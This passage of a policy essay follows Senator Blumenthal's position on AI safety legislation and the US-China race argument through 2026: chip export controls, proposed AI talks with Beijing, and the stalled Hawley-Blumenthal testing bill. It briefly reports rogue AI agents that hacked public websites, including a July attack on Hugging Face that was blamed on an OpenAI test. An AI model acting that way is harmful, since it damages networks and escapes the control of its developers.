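The decision still matters to his position, because selling the chips reduces the breathing room for regulation that Amodei described in 2023. So far the effect looks small. Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its data center revenue from H200 sales in China in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and the company said the licenses had not generated much interest. But advanced chips have also reached China through third countries, so official sales understate the supply.

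By September 2026 two bipartisan bills to tighten export controls were in a package of amendments to the annual defense bill. One would require devices that track the location of advanced chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar version 42 to 0. The other would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to adversaries, which addresses the gap on allies in the 2023 framework. *Roll Call* also reported that industry groups were lobbying against the bills, arguing that they would stifle innovation and hand AI supremacy to competitors. Companies were thus using the race argument against export controls as well as safety rules. William Dally of Nvidia had made a version of it to Blumenthal three years earlier.

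### Talks with Beijing

A government could also answer the race argument by getting China to accept the same limits. Blumenthal was doubtful in May 2026, when the Trump administration was planning talks with China on AI guardrails. "I think we're more competing than cooperating," he told Semafor. He was not sure China was a trustworthy partner, and he said talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

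This is the clearest statement of his view of China from these two years. He accepts that the two countries are rivals and does not expect China to agree to slow down. His case for safeguards therefore has to work even if China adopts none, so it depends on export controls and the benefits of the safeguards themselves.

Many of his colleagues were more hopeful, and in September 2026, 17 Democratic senators asked Trump to seek a formal AI safety agreement with President Xi Jinping. They wanted it to include common testing rules, a way to verify compliance and possibly a mutual pause in development. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) names five of the signers: Chris Van Hollen, who led the letter, Ben Ray Luján, Maria Cantwell, Warren and Tammy Duckworth. It is unconfirmed whether Blumenthal was among the other twelve, and signing would have been a marked change from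 what he said in May.

In their letter, the senators argued that "Protecting American safety and leadership in AI will require international cooperation," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A mutual pause would avoid Blumenthal's 2023 objection to America pausing alone. It would work only if each side could check on the other, so the senators asked for technical means of verification, citing the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also said that talks should not hold up stronger safeguards at home, and on that point at least, they and Blumenthal agreed.

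### The request for a vote

Nearly a year after introducing the testing bill, Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on it. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported their letter to congressional leaders on 15 September. The senators wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems, and that this left no doubt that such agents could damage the country's networks. They also said that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

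One such incident was a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hawley blamed an OpenAI test for the attack, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*. In a separate letter to OpenAI, which Capitol Releases published, one of the bill's sponsors cited reports of rogue agents as proof that "vigorous, mandatory independent auditing" was needed.

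The incident is good evidence that a company's own precautions can fail. It is less clear that the testing bill would have prevented it. The bill's ban on deployment does not apply to a system a company is still testing in its own custody, so the government would have had to find the danger early, through a program the developer had already joined. The attack does help Blumenthal answer the last step of the race argument, the claim that losing the lead to China is worse than whatever the rules would prevent. Systems that break into American networks harm the country whether or not it is ahead.

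House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump both opposed new rules. Johnson said that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and signaled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the November elections. Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that Xi had just announced that "China will be doing absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI."

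China's 2023 rule on generative AI contradicts Trump's claim about China, which is the plainest version of the race argument's second step. The 17 senators mentioned Chinese testing and registration requirements in their letter, though they were unsure how consistently China applied them. Johnson's objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns overly burdensome rules, and the testing bill does not say how long its tests may take.

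Other bills got more attention that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government stop the release of unsafe models. The draft is tougher than the testing bill, which has no such power, but it would also override state AI laws, giving companies the single national standard they wanted. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators might introduce a bipartisan bill within days. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A Republican objection then blocked a separate safety bill from Warner, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

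After the elections, other Democrats took positions close to Blumenthal's. In *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, Gioino (2026) reported that the Colorado senator wanted to race China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes, comparisons that Blumenthal's subcommittee had discussed in September 2023. In early December, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described Democrats looking beyond the dispute over chips. Blumenthal's plans for the testing bill are unclear. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire, and he and Hawley will have to reintroduce it.
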